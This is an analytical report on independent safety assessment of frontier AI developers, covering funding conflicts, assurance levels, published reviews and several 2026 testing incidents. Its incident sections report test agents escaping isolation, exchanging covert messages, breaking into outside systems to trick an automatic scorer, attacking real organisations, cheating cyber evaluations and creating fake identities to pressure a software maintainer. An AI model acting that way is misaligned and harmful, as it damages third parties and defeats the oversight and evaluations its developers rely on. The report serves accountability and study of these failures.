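Epoch AI, a non-profit that studies trends in AI, did not at first disclose that OpenAI had funded one of its benchmarks. In November 2024 Epoch announced FrontierMath, a set of very difficult, mostly unpublished problems written by mathematicians to test AI models. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved about 25 per cent of them, while earlier models had solved about 2 per cent. Epoch disclosed the funding only around then, in a revised version of its paper. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and their solutions. Several of the mathematicians said they hadn't known this when they wrote their problems.

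Tamay Besiroglu, one of Epoch's leaders, replied that the contract had barred Epoch from disclosing the arrangement until around the launch of o3. He admitted that Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell the mathematicians. He also said that OpenAI had promised verbally not to train on the problems, and that Epoch was preparing a separate set to check the results.

No evidence has emerged that OpenAI cheated. When Epoch tested the public version of o3 in April 2025, the model solved only about 10 per cent of the problems, but OpenAI had tested a different version with more computing power and on a different set of problems. The late disclosure was harmful even if OpenAI reported every score honestly. For several weeks, readers believed that the test's maker had no connection to OpenAI, and the mathematicians had no chance to decide whether to contribute on the real terms.

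Epoch had built a test for OpenAI, whereas an assessor under the Illinois law would audit a developer. But a confidentiality clause could hide an assessor's interests in the same way. Desai's proposal that assessors disclose commercial relationships before work begins would have prevented this. Epoch now publishes the dates and amounts of larger donations. For example, Epoch AI's *Funders* lists $22.7 million in general support from the foundation Coefficient Giving in October 2026.

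### Access, deadlines and friendships

An assessor that refuses fees still depends on the developer for access to future models. Brundage and colleagues warn that this dependence may discourage assessors from reporting findings that could lead the developer to withhold that access. METR has more to lose because it also uses its free model access for its own research.

Ottenheimer (2026), in *METR DFIR Role*, compares METR to a Boeing lobbyist wearing a crash investigator's badge. He cites METR's account of investigating an incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked another company. METR worked on OpenAI's premises, using data OpenAI had assembled and about $400,000 in credits OpenAI had donated. OpenAI could redact the report and commented on its structure, emphasis and tone. The comparison is unfair to METR, which disclosed all this itself and could hardly have studied OpenAI's records without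 OpenAI's help. But OpenAI didn't need to comment on emphasis and tone to protect secrets or correct mistakes, and an assessor could refuse such comments.

Developers also set the limits of a test. After two outside tests of its models went wrong in July 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced a review of how it agrees on the scope of tests and handles requests for model versions with weaker safeguards. The review may make testing safer, but it could also give less freedom to assessors, who would have little power to object.

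Short notice adds to the pressure on assessors. An assessor that gets access a week before a launch and finds something alarming on the fifth day has two days to confirm it. A false alarm could delay the launch needlessly and annoy the developer. The assessor may therefore call the result preliminary, and the developer may release the model before anyone has confirmed the problem or ruled it out.

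Assessors can also have personal ties to the developers they assess. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees (quoted in Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). Gyges argues that METR as a whole would probably have to withdraw from assessing Anthropic if its staff had to be as independent as financial auditors. METR has a conflict-of-interest policy and promises to disclose in its reports any conflicts it can't remove, and Apollo Research published its own norms in November 2025. Disclosure helps readers judge a report, but removing the affected person from the assessment would help more.

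Past employment at a developer doesn't necessarily make an assessor friendly to it. Barnes worked at OpenAI before she founded METR. Daniel Kokotajlo, who holds Apollo's reserved board seat, also worked at OpenAI and has publicly criticised its approach to safety since leaving in 2024. The prospect of a future job is probably a bigger problem, because AI companies pay so well.

Gyges's more serious objection is that Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has compared embedded assessors with the government supervisors who work inside some banks, but a bank can't remove its supervisors. Anthropic would probably face bad publicity if it expelled METR, which gives METR some protection, but less against smaller changes, such as answering questions more slowly or holding fewer meetings.

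### A few hundred specialists

Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that only a few hundred people worked full-time on assessing the safety of frontier AI at specialist non-profits and government institutes. METR had 35 staff in August, according to a Business Insider report relayed by the Chinese financial site 金融界 in *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026). It couldn't hire enough people even though it offered salaries of up to $503,000. Barnes told Business Insider that METR could raise the money it needed but that a shortage of talented people was holding it back.

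Six METR employees now work inside Anthropic. If METR sent six to each of the six companies that signed the White House accord, it would need 36 people, but it had only 35 employees in August. Secrecy makes the shortage worse. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, the strictest of which keeps information within a small group. An expert who knows one developer's secrets may therefore be unable to help colleagues assess its competitor.

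The shortage can also strengthen an assessor's bargaining position. A developer that must have a credible auditor by a deadline can't easily replace METR, so METR can insist on better terms, as it seems to have done this year. But a developer that will accept any auditor can instead hire a general security firm with little experience testing frontier models.

Developers can also use the shortage of assessors as an excuse. A full evaluation takes a team of specialists, but an assessor needs far fewer people to read a developer's test plan or sit in on its release meetings. A developer that says nobody is available to assess it may not have offered even this limited access.

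### What customers ask for

Business customers already consider SOC 2 examinations, in which an accounting firm examines a company's security controls and, if the company wishes, its controls over privacy, confidentiality and other matters. A Type 1 report covers whether the controls were well designed on a particular date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, often six or 12 months. Suppose a company's policy is to close employees' accounts on the day they leave. For a Type 1 report, the auditor checks the policy and how the company plans to carry it out. For a Type 2 report, the auditor also checks when accounts were closed for a sample of people who left. A company with either type of report can say it has SOC 2, so a customer who asks only that won't learn whether the auditor tested the controls over time.

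AIUC-1 is a newer standard for AI agents. The AI Underwriting Company (AIUC) designed it partly as a basis for insuring agents. The joint offering from the AICPA and AIUC combines it with SOC 2. For an airline's refund agent, for example, the SOC 2 auditor could check who can change the agent's instructions. The AIUC-1 testers could try to talk the agent into giving an undeserved refund, then try new methods in the next quarterly test.

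The certificate is useful for the airline, but it wouldn't show whether the frontier developer that trained the underlying model was guarding the model's weights or controlling its own internal research models. The two organisations also have commercial interests. AICPA members carry out SOC 2 examinations, and AIUC benefits if its standard becomes the usual requirement for insurance.

### Certificates that buyers didn't check

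Buyers may reward a company for having a certificate without caring how strict the assessment was. Delve is a start-up that automates security compliance. In March 2026 an anonymous author who claimed to have worked for one of its customers accused it of producing fake evidence and using auditors who approved reports without real checks. Delve called the allegations misleading and said that it provided templates and software, and that independent auditors issued the reports. Even if Delve's account is right, companies buying from its customers had no easy way to tell how carefully those auditors had worked.

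A much older dispute involved insurers and the security firm Trustwave, which had certified Heartland Payment Systems under the card industry's security standard. In 2008 hackers stole the details of more than 100 million payment cards from Heartland. Two insurers that had paid Heartland a total of $30 million sued Trustwave in 2018, alleging that it had missed the weaknesses and malware in Heartland's systems. Trustwave called the claims meritless. The insurers clearly cared whether the certificate was sound, but they sued only after they had paid for the damage, about a decade after the breach.

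There seems to be no good study of whether buyers of AI products pay more for a strict assessment. The TRUSTe seals suggest that many customers can't tell a strict assessment from a lax one. Large banks with their own security experts may read the list of failed controls at the back of a SOC 2 report, while smaller customers probably just file the report. Insurers could reward strictness more directly by charging less to insure agents that do well in each quarterly retest.

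### Who else could pay

Frontier AI assessors currently get most of their funding from philanthropy and developers. Brundage and colleagues list several alternatives but don't recommend one, because there is little evidence on how well they work. They think payment by insurers or regulators deserves particular attention. Two of the co-authors work for AIUC, which would benefit if insurers paid for assessments.

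| Who would pay | Why the assessor might be more honest | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Insurers | They lose money if they underestimate a risk | They care mainly about losses they cover |
| A pool run by a regulator | A developer can't reward or dismiss its assessor | The regulator may lack experts or face political pressure |
| Business customers in high-risk sectors | They suffer if the product fails | Each may wait for another to pay, and the developer can refuse access |
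| An industry levy run by an industry body | No single developer controls the money | The developers may jointly control the body |
| An industry levy run by an independent body | Developers have less say over who gets hired | Somebody has to appoint its managers and make developers pay |
| A mixture | Assessors don't depend on a single payer | Each payer may leave the hardest risks to the others |

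Insurers look attractive because they want accurate estimates, but a policy limit can distort which risks they want to investigate. Suppose a policy pays out at most $50 million. Each year, the developer's chatbot has a 10 per cent chance of causing $20 million in ordinary losses, and its most capable model has a 0.1 per cent chance of causing a $10 billion disaster. The expected harm is $2 million a year from the chatbot and $10 million a year from the disaster. Because of the limit, the insurer would expect to pay $2 million a year for the chatbot but only $50,000 for the disaster. It would have 40 times as much financial reason to investigate the chatbot, although the expected harm from the disaster is five times as large.

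Some insurers may not want to cover AI risks. In 2025 several large American insurers, including AIG and WR Berkley, sought regulators' permission to exclude AI-related liabilities from some policies. If a law required developers to carry extensive insurance, more insurers might have a reason to pay for careful assessments, but few could cover a $10 billion loss on their own.

A pool run by a regulator comes closest to the system that worked in Gujarat, where a central fund paid the auditors. The regulator would have to be able to recognise a good assessor, and the EU's AI Office, an obvious candidate in Europe, is already short of staff. The regulator could ask outside experts to help choose, but many of them work for the assessors that would compete for the money.

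A levy wouldn't have to be high. If six developers each had revenue of $10 billion, a levy of 0.1 per cent of revenue would raise $60 million a year. At a generous $1 million per specialist, including computing and office costs, that would pay for 60 people, nearly twice METR's staff in August. Unless somebody trained new specialists, most of the 60 would have to come from the few hundred who already do this work or from the developers.

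## What published assessments found and how far they could see

METR, the UK AI Security Institute and Irregular all published assessments of frontier models or developers in 2026. For one assessment, METR staff spent eleven weeks at a company, and for another they read a single document, so readers can't give every published conclusion the same weight. Brundage and colleagues designed the AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show these differences. A level describes how much readers still have to take on trust after an audit. It doesn't grade the developer, so even an AAL-4 audit could find that a model is dangerous.

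### The four assurance levels

An AAL-1 audit examines a specific system for a limited time, and the auditor relies heavily on information from the company. At AAL-2, the auditor sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and looks at risks across the whole company. At AAL-3, the auditor makes even fewer assumptions and covers all relevant systems, procedures and risks. An AAL-4 audit is continuous, and the auditor should be able to rule out that the company is deceiving it about anything important.

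Suppose a developer claims that its chatbot refuses almost every request for help with growing a dangerous virus. At AAL-1, an auditor might spend a few weeks sending disguised requests and take the company's word that the version tested is the one it sells. At AAL-2, the auditor might check the release records and ask which employees can use a version without filters. At AAL-3, the auditor would also want evidence that those records were complete. At AAL-4, the auditor would have to be sure, from month to month, that the company wasn't running an unfiltered copy on undisclosed servers.

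Brundage and colleagues consider AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet technically or organisationally feasible. To confirm that a company has no models other than those tested, an auditor would have to account for all the company's computing power, which nobody can yet do reliably. Continuous audits would also need permanent teams at every developer, and only a few hundred specialists do this work.

The two lower levels are more realistic. Brundage and colleagues want frontier audits in general to start at AAL-1 and the leading developers to move up to AAL-2 soon. In January 2026 they called AAL-1 the peak of current practice, because even the best assessors did not draw extensively on non-public information, whereas auditors in older industries do. Most assessors worked from public information and products on sale. When developers shared non-public information, they could influence the assessment's timing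 and scope and what the assessor published.

Many of the co-authors work for assessors, but they put the best existing work on the lowest level, which doesn't make their employers look good. Their recommendation, however, would create demand for longer and more expensive audits, so their rating of current practice is easier to trust than their advice about what developers should buy.

### A review of one document

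Anthropic publishes reports on the catastrophic risks from its models. Its August 2026 report is 186 pages long and covers February to July. According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment (roughly, a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend) in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low".

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the company's models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and very unlikely to be severely misaligned in every setting without anyone noticing. If a model were misaligned anyway, Anthropic expects its monitoring and other safeguards to prevent most of the possible catastrophes. The report includes a review of the argument by Claude, but Claude is Anthropic's own model, so the review is not independent.

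METR published its own review of this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk in July was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

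This reassurance is fragile because Anthropic is working to make its models more capable. If a July model was safe only because it was too weak to do much harm, customers can infer little from that about its successors. By the time the review appeared on 20 October, METR had published tests of two newer Claude models.

The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as "relatively lightweight". They could find gaps in the argument but had no good way to find errors in the evidence. For example, Anthropic disclosed in August that the filters meant to block help with chemical and biological weapons had a gap for eleven months. Anthropic hadn't noticed the gap, so nobody could have found it by reading an earlier Anthropic report.

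Still, the internal version gave the reviewers examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, and these led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it but did neither. The reviewers made only minor changes after Anthropic's comments, and their conclusions stayed the same.

METR's review falls below AAL-1, even though it covered Anthropic's safeguards as well as its models. METR did not test any systems and could not check what Anthropic had written.

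### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's November assessment was much more thorough. METR wanted to know whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, which could shorten the time available to prepare for more dangerous models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half people working full time. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, training, staff numbers and the use of AI.

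METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main evidence came from Anthropic's version of an index that combines many test scores into one number. Since October 2025 the index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

The confidence interval covers only the statistical uncertainty within one method of analysis. Other reasonable methods gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Anthropic would have gained about five extra weeks of progress in a year at 1.1, and nearly two extra years at 2.9. When METR included models from every developer in the index, its estimate fell to 1.4. METR said this could be because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, or because its models are less tuned to standard tests than its competitors' models are.

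METR also guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration. METR was much less sure about the 80 per cent figure, and it thought other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025.

Readers can't check most of this because of Anthropic's redactions. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers can see where the gaps are. But it said that much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be read in several ways, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to interpret it. Readers therefore have to trust METR to have judged ambiguous evidence well, as well as to have reported it honestly.

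METR made one of its more useful findings by comparing the public and private versions of the same Anthropic text. In the public report, released in August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97.

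The public sentence was true of the central estimate, but a reader could easily have imagined a figure like 1.3. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. To catch and report this kind of problem, an assessor needs the unpublished version and permission to describe the difference, but no special tests.

The November assessment comes closer to AAL-2 than METR's other work does. METR saw a lot of non-public data, spoke to staff, and had enough time to try several methods. But it studied one question about the company and left out most of what an AAL-2 audit would cover, such as how well Anthropic protects its model weights. Lorica adds that METR did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models. METR also relied on data that Anthropic had collected. The November work is best described as a very good AAL-1 assessment with some of the access of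 AAL-2.

### Tests that models outgrow

METR's tests before a release are quicker and usually reveal less. In June, METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. The model solved some tasks that had defeated every public model METR had previously tested. It still sometimes misread complicated instructions, and it focused on the wrong measures of success in a more open-ended research task. METR judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

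METR had hoped to find an upper limit to the model's abilities but couldn't, because its tasks were too easy. When a model does well on an assessor's hardest tests, the assessor learns only that the model is at least that good. The same month, METR tried to measure how long OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could work on software without help, but didn't get a usable figure.

By September METR had changed its approach. For Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. It also ran a few tests of its own during ten business days of access, half the time the EU's Code gives as suitable for most evaluations. This lets METR consider far more evidence than it could produce itself, but it also has to trust the developer more while becoming less able to contradict the developer with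 its own tests.

Findings can also be out of date when they appear. METR made its observations about Claude Mythos 5.2 on 23 September but published them on 9 November (METR, 2026), after Anthropic had a chance to review and edit the text. METR thought the model was substantially better than Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. When these observations appeared, METR had already published the November assessment, which drew on much more internal information, and it referred readers to that assessment for a broader picture.

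### Three views of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) described the model as the company's first to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, meaning that, with suitable tools and access, it could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

Irregular, which OpenAI has hired for such work, also found a serious danger. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* concludes that attackers using the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, because the model consistently found and exploited serious vulnerabilities. The model scored 52 per cent on evasion, against 51 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and did not succeed against fully hardened targets in Irregular's tests. This doesn't necessarily contradict OpenAI, since "fully hardened" may be a stricter standard than "well-protected",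 but a customer's idea of how safe a strong defence is could depend on which of the two documents they read.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested how GPT-6 Astra behaves when nobody has asked it to attack. On 28 September, AISI reported in general terms that the model carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. In a supply-chain attack, someone tampers with software that others rely on, so that the damage spreads to them.

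The comparison is worrying, but on its own it doesn't show how often the model misbehaves. The rate could have risen from one simulation in a thousand to two in a thousand, or from one in five to two in five. The model might also behave differently on a real network than in a simulation. The institute's public report appeared 25 days after the release, when customers were already using the model, though the institute may have warned OpenAI earlier.

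Good behaviour in tests is also hard to interpret. Six days after the release, OpenAI added to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes the company's own tests, that the absence of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings. This also applies to outsiders' tests. AISI reported in July that it had found models cheating in all its evaluations of cyber abilities, and in other work it found that letting models use more computing power changes how capable they appear.

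The AISI test is AAL-1 at most. It covers one model's behavior, so it couldn't support conclusions about OpenAI as a whole, even with the deepest access.

| Assessment | What the assessor had | Main finding | Approximate level |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR on misalignment, October | Anthropic's internal risk report | Risk low, mainly because abilities were limited | Below AAL-1 |
| METR on AI-driven research, November | Eleven weeks, about 15 interviews, internal data | Models improving about twice as fast | AAL-1, with some AAL-2 access |
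| METR on Claude Mythos 5, June | Model access, 38 hard tasks, a little information from Anthropic | No upper limit found | AAL-1 at most |
| AISI on GPT-6 Astra, September | Simulated environments | More unsanctioned attacks than earlier models | AAL-1 at most |

### Outside reviews of developers' security

Outsiders have published much less about how well developers defend themselves. METR lists two such reviews for 2026, each of which took three weeks and found several new vulnerabilities. In the first, a METR employee attacked some of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring and securing AI agents. In the second, published in October, a METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reviewed OpenAI's system for spotting misaligned behaviour.

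These reviews required less trust in the developer than METR's review of the risk report did, because the testers attacked the systems themselves. At both companies, one or two people found new weaknesses within three weeks, so a larger team with more time would probably find others. AISI has also been testing frontier developers' internal monitors and published early lessons in July.

Most of this work concerns defences against a company's own AI agents. A developer could monitor its agents very well and still lose its model weights to a bribed engineer. None of the eight assessments on METR's list of updates for 2026 is mainly about protecting weights. The misalignment chapter of Anthropic's August report covers weight security in less than a page.

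Developers have probably commissioned more reviews of weight security than the public knows about. Penetration testers normally report to their clients in confidence, and a list of unrepaired weaknesses would be very useful to a thief. But a developer could publish, with little risk, who tested its defences, how long they spent and which parts of the company they covered. It could also publish how many serious weaknesses they found and how many remained after six months. Customers could then tell whether the testers had seriously tried to steal the weights.

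A developer also has less reason to publish bad news about its security than about its models' behaviour. If a chatbot is easy to trick, users will soon find out and publicise it. But outsiders need the developer's permission to legally test whether its weights can be stolen, so the developer can keep a security weakness quiet for much longer.

Assessors' own security also matters, because they hold several developers' secrets. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key to public models and had later probed its public systems for weaknesses. It believes they reached no sensitive information. METR's disclosure shows that an organisation can publish its own security incidents without helping future attackers much, but here too the public must rely mainly on the victim's account.

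### What changed after outsiders reported

There is little public evidence that outside findings have delayed a release. Most of the assessments above came too late to delay one, since METR's October review covered models from July and AISI reported on a model already on sale. Private findings may have had more effect. Brundage and colleagues report that government testers found problems that developers fixed before release, though fixing a safeguard is a much smaller step than cancelling a launch.

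METR has more clearly changed what developers write. It reviewed an unredacted version of Anthropic's February report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 might commit sabotage, then a second version dated 3 March, and expected Anthropic to update the public report to resemble the second version (METR, 2026). METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that another February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low, and METR again expected Anthropic to change the public text (METR, 2026).

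These changes are valuable if they make the report more accurate. They can also give a flattering impression of a company that revises its argument without changing its practices. An assessor can help readers tell the difference by publishing its original objections along with its final opinion, as METR did with both February reports.

METR also published its recommendations for OpenAI's safety experiments on gpt-oss, a family of models whose weights anyone can download, and described how OpenAI followed up on its advice. Advice about such models is of little use after release, because the developer can't recall downloaded copies.

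A more consequential change may have followed METR's work in November. Anthropic has an early warning threshold for AI that speeds up research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but called it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Five days later, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold.

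Anthropic said it based the decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed in current ones. It also had its own data and a reason to be careful about what it told investors. METR's review probably made it harder for Anthropic to keep saying that the threshold was some way off, but the timing alone doesn't prove that the review led to the decision.

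Preparing for an outside assessment can itself uncover problems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that, while assembling material for METR, the company found transcripts its own search had missed, which revealed a fourth case of Claude gaining unauthorised access to other organisations' systems.

Outsiders would struggle to notice delays even if they were common. Developers rarely announce release dates far in advance, so a launch that slips by three weeks after a bad test looks the same as one that happens on schedule. An assessor could show its influence by publishing when it reported a serious finding and what the developer changed before release, but it would often need the developer's permission.

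### The selection problem

The public can read an assessment based on inside access only if the developer granted that access and allowed publication. The published findings are therefore a selection, and developers have a reason to favor reassuring ones.

Suppose assessors complete 20 assessments, ten reassuring and ten alarming, and developers allow nine of the reassuring ones and four of the alarming ones to be published. About 31 per cent of the 13 published reports are alarming, compared with half of all the assessments. Readers would get the wrong impression of the industry even if every published report were accurate.

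Much of the selection happens before an assessment produces any findings that a company could suppress. A company that suspects its security is poor can invite an assessor to test its chatbot instead, or invite nobody. METR lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as participants in its pilot risk assessments. Its published work can't show whether companies that have never taken part are safer or more dangerous than these five.

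Selection can also make an open company look bad. METR's list for 2026 includes four reviews of developers' risk reports, and all four concern Anthropic. Someone who ranked developers by the number of METR's criticisms would put Anthropic last, while a company that had never shown anyone an internal risk report would have a clean record. If customers and journalists reason this way, other companies will see little advantage in being open.

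Criticism is more credible than reassurance when the developer could have blocked both. Anthropic had a veto over the October review but still let METR publish the words "far from adequate". A favourable review under the same terms would be weaker evidence, because readers couldn't know whether Anthropic would have allowed an unfavourable one. A missing report isn't necessarily damning, however, because the assessor may have run out of time or found nothing worth publishing.

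METR's right to disclose Anthropic's redactions in November reduced the problem, but a public register would reduce it further. Medical researchers often register a trial before they know its result, which makes it easier to notice when they never publish the result. If developers and assessors registered each assessment before it began, with its subject and expected date, outsiders could ask about any that never appeared.

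Models with downloadable weights are a partial exception, because assessors can test them without asking the developer. AISI found that two recent ones, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well in cyber tests as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. Their developers had no say over whether AISI published the result. But AISI could not learn from these tests how either developer protects its unreleased models, because downloading a model doesn't give an assessor access to the company.

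## What security incidents and uninvited tests revealed

Security incidents are a rough check on earlier assessments, because they expose weaknesses that assessors missed or never looked for. Between July and September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google disclosed that models they were testing had broken into other organisations' systems. Britain's AISI disclosed that agents in one of its tests had tried to deceive and attack real people. Most of these tests measured hacking ability, so the testers had switched off some of the public versions' safeguards.

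### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

In July OpenAI was testing several models on a very hard set of hacking exercises. It intended the agents to work separately and without internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents got around both restrictions, used a shared software store to exchange messages, and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and data. An unreleased research model did most of this, though GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also read 956 secrets stored in OpenAI's own systems.

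OpenAI had several chances to notice earlier. In late May an internal team saw an agent using the message board and agents reaching the internet. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert that staff traced to the message board, but they let the test continue. On 4 July the agents' activity crashed the software store. The security team rebuilt it, which happened to wipe the message board, and the tests resumed.

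The agents first ran code on Hugging Face's servers on 11 July. Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack, and announced it on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether OpenAI's data was affected, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI did not connect its agents with the attack until 20 July, nine days after the break-in and about eight weeks after its staff had first seen agents breaking the rules.

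In its first announcement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its own security team had discovered the activity. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) cites Reuters sources familiar with the investigation, who said OpenAI noticed only after somebody had notified the FBI. Both accounts could be true. An OpenAI alert did start the company's investigation, but it came on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face had publicly disclosed the incident.

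OpenAI says it had "tested and validated" the closed environment, but it mentions no outside check before the incident. AISI had tested GPT-5.6 Sol's ability to carry out long hacking operations, but apparently no outsider had tested whether OpenAI could contain the model.

After the attack, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent a total of six days at OpenAI investigating on behalf of METR (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). OpenAI had asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, a period that includes the attack but not the warnings in May and June or OpenAI's response from 19 July. They could therefore learn much more about the agents' behaviour than about the company's.

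The investigators still corrected OpenAI's first explanation of the attack, which was that the agents were looking for the exercises' solutions. They found that the agents already had a way to produce answers and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it. A company that believed the first explanation might have focused on hiding the solutions better, which would have done little to stop these agents.

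In late September OpenAI disclosed that its models had also interacted with US government websites in unexpected ways (ABC News' *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (2026)). "Interacted" could mean much less than a break-in, so this disclosure alone is weak evidence of another security failure.

### Anthropic's four cases and Meta's

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic began on 23 July and had found three cases by the next day. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that all three took place in or around a test environment belonging to Irregular, the commercial assessor. The models were told that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular.

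Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with an exercise's fictional target, and got into a database holding several hundred rows. Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 real systems installed, then used stolen credentials to enter a security company's systems. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one, but stopped once it concluded that the target was real.

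The earliest of these cases dated from April, and nobody at Anthropic or Irregular noticed it for about three months. The two victims Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not noticed either. Anthropic did not find the fourth case, from January, until August. It then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

Anthropic also changed its explanation of the incidents. In July it considered them closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. After a longer analysis, it concluded that the models had acted recklessly and dismissed good evidence that they were on the real internet. It admitted that it had relied too much on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. METR is now investigating with much better access than the six days at OpenAI allowed. Its agreement runs for an initial eight weeks and lets Anthropic's staff share confidential information.

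Meta disclosed its case on 5 August. Its Muse Spark 1.1 model had reached the internet during a hacking test and attacked another organisation, according to a letter to Mark Zuckerberg from the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026). Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular (The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026)). It is unclear who discovered the break-in or how long that took.

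All five cases involved the same assessor. An assessor with several clients can apply what it learns from one to the others, but it can also repeat a mistake at each of them. If the law required outside testing and only three or four firms could do it, one firm's faulty setup could affect much of the industry.

### When a government assessor's test went wrong

AISI, by contrast, had deliberately given its agents internet access. In late July it ran a hacking exercise 122 times with several models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in ten of those runs. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and created fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused.

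The behaviour began on 25 July, and AISI's security team noticed unusual data traffic on 28 July. It stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the test live, and it concedes it was too slow to reconsider open internet access as models improved. This case shows that a government assessor can run a dangerous test even though it doesn't depend on developers for money.

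### The warnings from OpenAI's staff

Marcus (2026), in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, reproduces the start of a New York Times article about two OpenAI employees who emailed top executives months before the incident. They were worried that the company wasn't monitoring its newest models properly during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. The employees said the company added no safeguards.

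The reporters saw the messages, so there is good evidence that the employees gave the warning. The claim that nothing changed depends more on the employees' word. OpenAI answered this specific accusation in general terms, saying that it is committed to safety and acts promptly on reported issues, as summarised in The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026). In its own account of the incident, OpenAI concedes that the system for monitoring models' written reasoning was not running on these tests, which supports the employees on one point.

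An assessor who interviewed the right employees might have heard the same complaint before July. But the employees would have needed permission to talk, and the assessor would have needed to ask about internal testing, not just the next release.

### Which checks might have caught these failures

The last column of this table is inference, and it benefits from hindsight.

| Incident | Who noticed first | Delay before the tester knew | Check that might have caught it |
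|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July | Hugging Face | Nine days from the break-in | Audit of alerts and monitoring, or a penetration test of the test environment |
| Anthropic, three cases from April on | Anthropic | Up to about three months | Test of the internet connection before each exercise |
| Anthropic, January | Anthropic | About seven months | The same connection test |
| Meta, disclosed in August | Unclear | Unclear | The same connection test |
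| AISI, July | AISI | About three days | Independent review of the test's design |

The failures at Anthropic and Meta would have been the easiest to catch. Trying to open a website from the test machine would have taken minutes. Reading transcripts would have been much less reliable. Only six of the 141,006 runs in Anthropic's first search involved a break-in, so an auditor who read 1,000 of them at random would have had about a 4 per cent chance of seeing at least one.

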